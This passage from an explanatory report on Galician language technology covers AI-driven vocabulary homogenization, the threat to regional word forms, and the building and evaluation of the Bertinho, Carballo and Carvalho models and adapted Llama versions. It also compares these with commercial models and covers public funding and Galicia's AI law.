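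Fitterer and colleagues found no such decline in about 62,000 online news articles from 20 English-speaking countries, roughly half from 2018 and half from 2024. Two of their three measures of vocabulary barely changed, and the third showed more variety in 2024. However, words that LLMs favour, such as "delve", rose from 0.23% to 0.35% of the text.

The two studies measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. One of the measures that barely changed counts how many different words appear in each stretch of 50. If every newspaper adopted the same style, with the same rich vocabulary, this count could stay the same or go up. Fitterer and colleagues doubt that their measures can detect homogenization in such a large collection. They suggest tracking individual words instead, including regional ones, because greater variety in one area can hide the loss of rare words in another.

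### Regional words and Galician

Some evidence comes from Spanish. In *Identidad lingüística en declive*, Contreras (2026) surveyed 682 students at the University of Pamplona in Colombia and compared texts students had written with and without AI. The AI-assisted texts followed similar patterns and had an impersonal tone. Contreras fears that students from the Caribbean coast, the Andes and other regions will give up local features for a "neutral" Spanish, and notes that models tend to use formal connectors such as "por lo tanto" (therefore) rather than "pues" (so, well). But teachers have long encouraged formal connectors in essays, and a more formal, impersonal essay doesn't show that a student has lost any dialect.

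Galician presents the same difficulty. The plural of "can" (dog) is traditionally "cans" in western Galicia, "cas" in the centre and "cais" in the east, and the written standard has "cans". A chatbot that always writes "cans" does what schools and publishers already do. This may help people who grew up speaking Galician but never learned to write it. The models can do more damage where people still write as they speak, in private messages, on social media or in the dialogue of a novel. If someone from the east asks a chatbot to tidy up a message and it changes "cais" to "cans", the regional form is lost from one of the few places where people write it.

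Sampling and tuning work the same way in every language, so the pressure towards common forms should exist in Galician too, and it may be stronger there. The largest open Galician corpus contains hardly any books, so a model trained on it gets little of the fiction in which authors reproduce regional speech. Raising the temperature can't make up for this, because if a model has learned a probability of practically zero for "cais", it will stay practically zero at any reasonable setting. Different models may also write more alike in Galician than in English. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found that models from the same family had similarly rich vocabularies, which they attribute to shared training data. With so little Galician text available, most developers will use much the same collection.

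A language model usually moves people writing in English towards a form of English that many already use. When people write in Galician, it may also move them towards another language, Spanish or Portuguese, if it has learned much of its Galician from those languages.

Researchers could test this in Galician at little cost. They could collect stories and messages that people from different parts of Galicia wrote before ChatGPT, have several current models correct them, and count how many regional forms remain. They could also use the measures of vocabulary and sentence length from Gómez-Rodríguez's first news study, which don't need the detailed grammar that exists only for English. A human proofreader should correct the same texts, because a proofreader would also remove some regional forms, and only the losses beyond those are due to the models.

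## What has been done to give Galician its own language technology, and is it enough?

Researchers at two Galician universities, A Coruña and Santiago de Compostela, have built and openly released several language models for Galician. The first could only analyse text, but later ones can generate it. The researchers made most of these later models by training existing ones further on Galician text.

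### From Bertinho to Carballo

In 2021, Vilares, Garcia and Gómez-Rodríguez presented Bertinho, a BERT model for Galician, in versions with 6 and 12 layers. BERT models learn by filling in words hidden from a sentence. Bertinho can't hold a conversation, but programmers use models of this type as components of other programs, such as parsers or tools that find names in a text.

Models that write Galician followed in 2023 and 2024. Gamallo and colleagues presented two, both called Carballo ("oak"), as the first generative LLMs for the language, although *Conversations in Galician* (Bao, Pérez and Parapar, 2023) had already described a conversational model from A Coruña. The Carballo models each have 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), as does Carvalho, the Galician-Portuguese model of 2024. That was small even then, since GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

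The team in Santiago had too little Galician text to train a good model from scratch. They used continued pretraining instead, which means taking a model that already knows other languages and training it further in a new one. They did this in four steps:

1. They chose two base models. One began as the multilingual BLOOM and the other as Cerebras-GPT, which had learned only from English. A Catalan project, AINA, had already adapted both to Catalan, Spanish and English.
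2. They built a new tokenizer from Galician text, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.
3. A model stores a list of numbers for each token. Where a token was in both the old and the new vocabulary, they kept its list. All the others started from the average of the old lists. "Casa" could therefore keep what the model had learned about it from Spanish and Catalan, while a token found only in Galician had to start almost from nothing.
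4. They trained the model to predict the next token in their Galician corpus, exactly as in ordinary training. The rest of the network started with what it had learned from the other languages.

Six linguists then read continuations of 60 Galician passages, some written by people and some by the models. They found errors of form in 41% of the continuations by the BLOOM-based model and 22% of those by the English-based one, but also in 27% of the human ones. The human errors were nearly all in punctuation, and the models had learned to make the same errors from the corpus. Content was a bigger problem, with 28% of the machine continuations judged incoherent, compared with 9% of the human ones. The incoherent machine continuations usually changed the subject abruptly.

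The models could do little beyond writing. On a four-choice reading test, they got 23% and 27% of the questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Adapting Llama

The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has the opposite problem. It answers 81% of the same reading questions correctly but mixes Spanish and English into its Galician. Groups in both cities tried to improve its Galician.

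Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Underrepresented Languages*, started from the version of Llama already tuned to follow instructions. They left the original network unchanged and trained a small addition with 20 million parameters, or 0.25% of the total. Training took 16 hours and used about a thirtieth of the passages they had prepared from the Galician corpus.

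A larger Llama model then compared answers to 500 instructions. It rated the adapted model's Galician higher in 41.6% of cases and the original's in 37.6%. That is a difference of 20 answers, which could easily be chance. It rated the adapted model above Carballo in 72.4% of cases and below it in 14.0%, but nobody had tuned Carballo to follow instructions.

In *Continued Pretraining and Interpretability-Based Evaluation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Rodríguez, Paniagua Suárez and colleagues in Santiago tried six ways of training the untuned Llama further. They included some Spanish, English, Catalan and Portuguese text so that the model would not lose its other languages. Three of the versions were also trained on worked examples of tasks, such as questions with their answers. The table shows their results on three of the Galician tests.

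| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Further training (tokens) | Reading (guessing: 25%) | Story endings (guessing: 50%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 80.7% | 68.0% | 2.6 |
| Large, noisy corpus | 15.9 billion | 32.0% | 71.3% | 20.8 |
| Small, clean corpus | 348 million | 43.1% | 65.6% | 14.7 |
| Small, with more Portuguese | 346 million | 27.2% | 50.9% | 0.7 |
| Small, with Galician tasks | 354 million | 56.3% | 69.0% | 22.7 |
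| Small, with translation tasks | 383 million | 29.3% | 64.3% | 16.3 |
| Small, with varied tasks in several languages | 378 million | 50.0% | 68.6% | 3.1 |

The fall in reading from 81% to 32% is an example of catastrophic forgetting. Training in Galician changes the same connections that the model used for answering questions, so it can lose that ability while its Galician improves. Including examples of tasks in the training text reduces the loss. The version trained with Galician tasks scored 56%, although they made up only 1.6% of its text. Rodríguez and colleagues describe its performance as close to the original's, which is fair for story endings and several other tests, but not for reading, where it is 24 points behind.

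The small corpus did about as well as the large one with a forty-fifth of the text. The large corpus came out ahead on seven of the study's 13 measures and the small one on six, with no examples of tasks in either version. One likely reason is that a model trained on noisy text learns the mistakes in it, as the punctuation errors in Carballo suggest. Another is that two thirds of the small corpus was Galician, compared with a sixth of the large one. A shorter training run also gives less opportunity to overwrite what the model had already learned.

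Training on more Portuguese should also help, because it is so close to Galician. In *Enhancing Large Language Models for Underrepresented Varieties*, Rodríguez, Gamallo and colleagues (2025) compared two new Carvalho models, both based on Llama 3.1. Both were trained on 232 million tokens of clean Galician, but one also had 250 million tokens of Portuguese and the other only 29 million. The model with more Portuguese scored 60% on the Galician reading test, compared with 50% for the other, and 72% compared with 63% on a test of recognising paraphrases.

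However, it had also seen two and a half times as much text from task examples, which raise scores by themselves. In the table, the version with more Portuguese did much worse than the plain small one. It had only 18 million extra tokens of Portuguese, too few to explain scores close to guessing, so something else probably went wrong in that run. The two papers also aren't independent, because the Carvalho model with little Portuguese has the same scores as the last version in the table and is almost certainly the same model. To settle the matter, someone would have to train two models with the same task examples and change only the amount of Portuguese.

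Training a model only on Portuguese is clearly not enough for Galician. The same paper measures surprisal, which is higher when a model gives the next word a lower probability. Carvalho averaged 2.08 in Galician, and GlorIA, trained only on European Portuguese, averaged 5.14. If these are natural logarithms, Carvalho typically gave the next word a probability of about 12%, and GlorIA about 0.6%.

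### Judging the Galician

A model can choose the right answer to a reading question without writing any Galician, so task scores don't show how well it writes. For the Carvalho study, evaluators read 100 Galician texts by the original Llama and 100 by the Carvalho model with more Portuguese. Llama made many more errors of form, mainly because it switched into Spanish or English. The two models differed much less in content. Llama's average surprisal, an automatic measure, was 2.12, almost the same as Carvalho's, so it did not reflect a difference that was obvious to readers.

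The study behind the table has the same problem. Native speakers found that the adapted models they evaluated wrote better Galician than the original Llama. But the correlation between their judgments and automatic measures of language quality was below 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the correlation with task scores was 0.17. The judgments are not very precise either, because each of the four readers evaluated a different model, and a strict reader could have made a good model look bad.

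Using another LLM as the judge is cheaper. Bao and colleagues told theirs to consider grammar, precision, richness of vocabulary and, above all, whether the answer was in Galician rather than Portuguese or Spanish. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) also has its judge check whether the text sounds like a native speaker's and whether it changes language halfway through. These are sensible criteria, but the judge may not be good enough at Galician to apply them. In A Coruña the judge was also a Llama 3.1 model, and Meta doesn't list Galician among the languages that Llama 3.1 supports. If a judge has learned the same Spanish-influenced Galician as the model it is evaluating, it will not detect the influence.

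Bao and colleagues also used BLEU to measure how closely the answers matched reference answers. The adapted model scored 23.1 and the original 21.0, but the references were machine translations from English, so the adapted model may have scored higher partly because it writes more like a translation program.

People can also disagree about what counts as an error. Many Galicians say "carretera" for "road", as in Spanish, although the standard word is "estrada". A proofreader would correct it in a report but might leave it in a novel's dialogue. Disagreements over Portuguese forms involve whether Galician is a separate language. The Royal Galician Academy and the regional government treat it as one, while the reintegrationist movement regards it as a variety of Portuguese and wants its spelling to be closer to Portuguese. A reintegrationist may therefore choose a spelling that an official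 examiner would mark wrong. Anyone who trains a model on both Galician and Portuguese should say which standard it is meant to follow.

### Do commercial models make a Galician model unnecessary?

The newest evidence on commercial models in Galician comes from Gómez-Rodríguez's group. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) had LLMs translate the subtitles of Soviet comedies, mostly into English but also, for one film, *Ivan Vasilievich Changes Profession*, into Galician. They scored only lines that Russian speakers still quote, 11 of them in this film.

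Martínez, a native speaker of Galician, marked the translations by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Without help, the model made the equivalent of 0.24 major errors per line, or between two and three in the 11 lines. The recurring mistakes came from misunderstanding the Russian. In one line, a character lists a tape recorder and a medallion and names their owners, and the joke is that somebody has stolen them. GPT-5.2 usually wrote that the owners have them. In some versions, it also had a man introduce himself with the feminine "encantada" (pleased to meet you).

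Claude Sonnet 5.5, used as an automatic judge, gave GPT-5.2's translations almost the same score in all three target languages: 0.63 errors per line in Galician, 0.61 in Spanish and 0.57 in English. This suggests that GPT-5.2 translates into Galician almost as well as into the other two. But 11 jokes are a very small sample, and a judge focused on whether a joke works may miss Spanish phrasing in the Galician translation.

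Without help, the newer GPT-6 Sol did no better in Galician, scoring 0.73 with a wide margin of error. When the researchers gave it notes on why each line was difficult, its score improved to 0.16. No native speaker graded these translations.

*Language Equality has a Price* tested nine LLMs in 30 languages on games that included word games and negotiations. It did not include Carballo or Carvalho, so it can't show how far they are behind the best models, but its results for other small languages suggest that the gap is large. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 out of 100 in Maltese, slightly more than in English, and 84.9 in Irish. In all 24 official EU languages, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 beat every model whose parameters are public. The one public model with 8 billion parameters, the size of the Llama that both Galician groups adapted, averaged 16.

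Galician was not among the 30 languages. Maltese has far fewer speakers, but EU institutions translate a great deal of text into it, and Galician has no such supply. The games also reward following the rules and being understood, which a model can do in rather plain language. Even so, a model that plays them well in Maltese, Spanish and Portuguese is unlikely to be bad at Galician. Someone who wants a chatbot that answers well in Galician is probably better off with a commercial one.

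A public model has other advantages. A hospital or court can run it on its own computers, so confidential documents stay there. The model's owner can't withdraw it from people who already have a copy, and linguists can find out what text it was trained on. But these models aren't fully independent of large companies, because Meta did most of the training behind the newer ones.

The corpora and tests are likely to stay useful longer than the models. When a better base model appears, researchers can adapt it with the same Galician text, and the model's developer can use the open corpus too. If commercial models already write good Galician, public money is better spent on clean text and regular tests by native speakers than on trying to match those models.

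### Public funding and the law

Most of the work in Santiago is part of the Nós project, which the university started to provide open language technology for Galician. According to Gamallo and colleagues, the regional government funded it through agreements with the university in 2021 and 2022. The Spanish government and the EU's recovery fund also paid for it, as part of ILENIA, a national project to develop digital resources for Spain's languages. ALIA, the Spanish government's programme for building open language models, helped to fund the newer Carvalho models. The team used a supercomputer in Barcelona to train the one with more Portuguese.

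Cooperation between projects for different languages has been useful, since the Carballo models started from AINA's work on Catalan. The funding is less secure, because the EU's recovery fund is due to make its last payments at the end of 2026 and a corpus needs new text every year to keep up with the language.

The money has also paid for asking the owners of texts for permission to use them, which a web crawler can't do. Owners agreed to hand over 401 million words, nearly a fifth of the Galician corpus. Only 104 of the documents were books. At the same average length, another 1,000 books would add about 70 million words, a small addition to the whole corpus but a large one to the clean part that worked so well in training.

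Galicia also has an AI programme for 2026–2028 and its own AI law, Law 2/2025, which deals largely with how the regional administration buys and uses AI. Opposition politicians have criticised the law's language rights as minimal. A general commitment to promote Galician would do little for someone using a public chatbot. It would help more if the administration had native speakers test each system before signing a contract, and refused to buy any that worked worse in Galician than in Spanish. Suppliers would then have a commercial reason to improve their Galician.

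Gómez-Rodríguez has no proposals for language policy on record, so these measures can't be checked against his demands. His defence of investment in basic research doesn't extend to Nós and ILENIA, which fund tools and data that people can use now. His advice to check what an LLM writes is more relevant, because checking is the weakest part of the work on Galician. The studies described here that used human readers had between one and six each, and Bao and colleagues had none for their version of Llama.

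His group's film study suggests another use for experts. People produced the notes that helped GPT-6 Sol by correcting an LLM's explanations, which took each person less than a day per film. A broadcaster that wanted good Galician subtitles could do the same with a commercial model instead of waiting for a Galician one to catch up.
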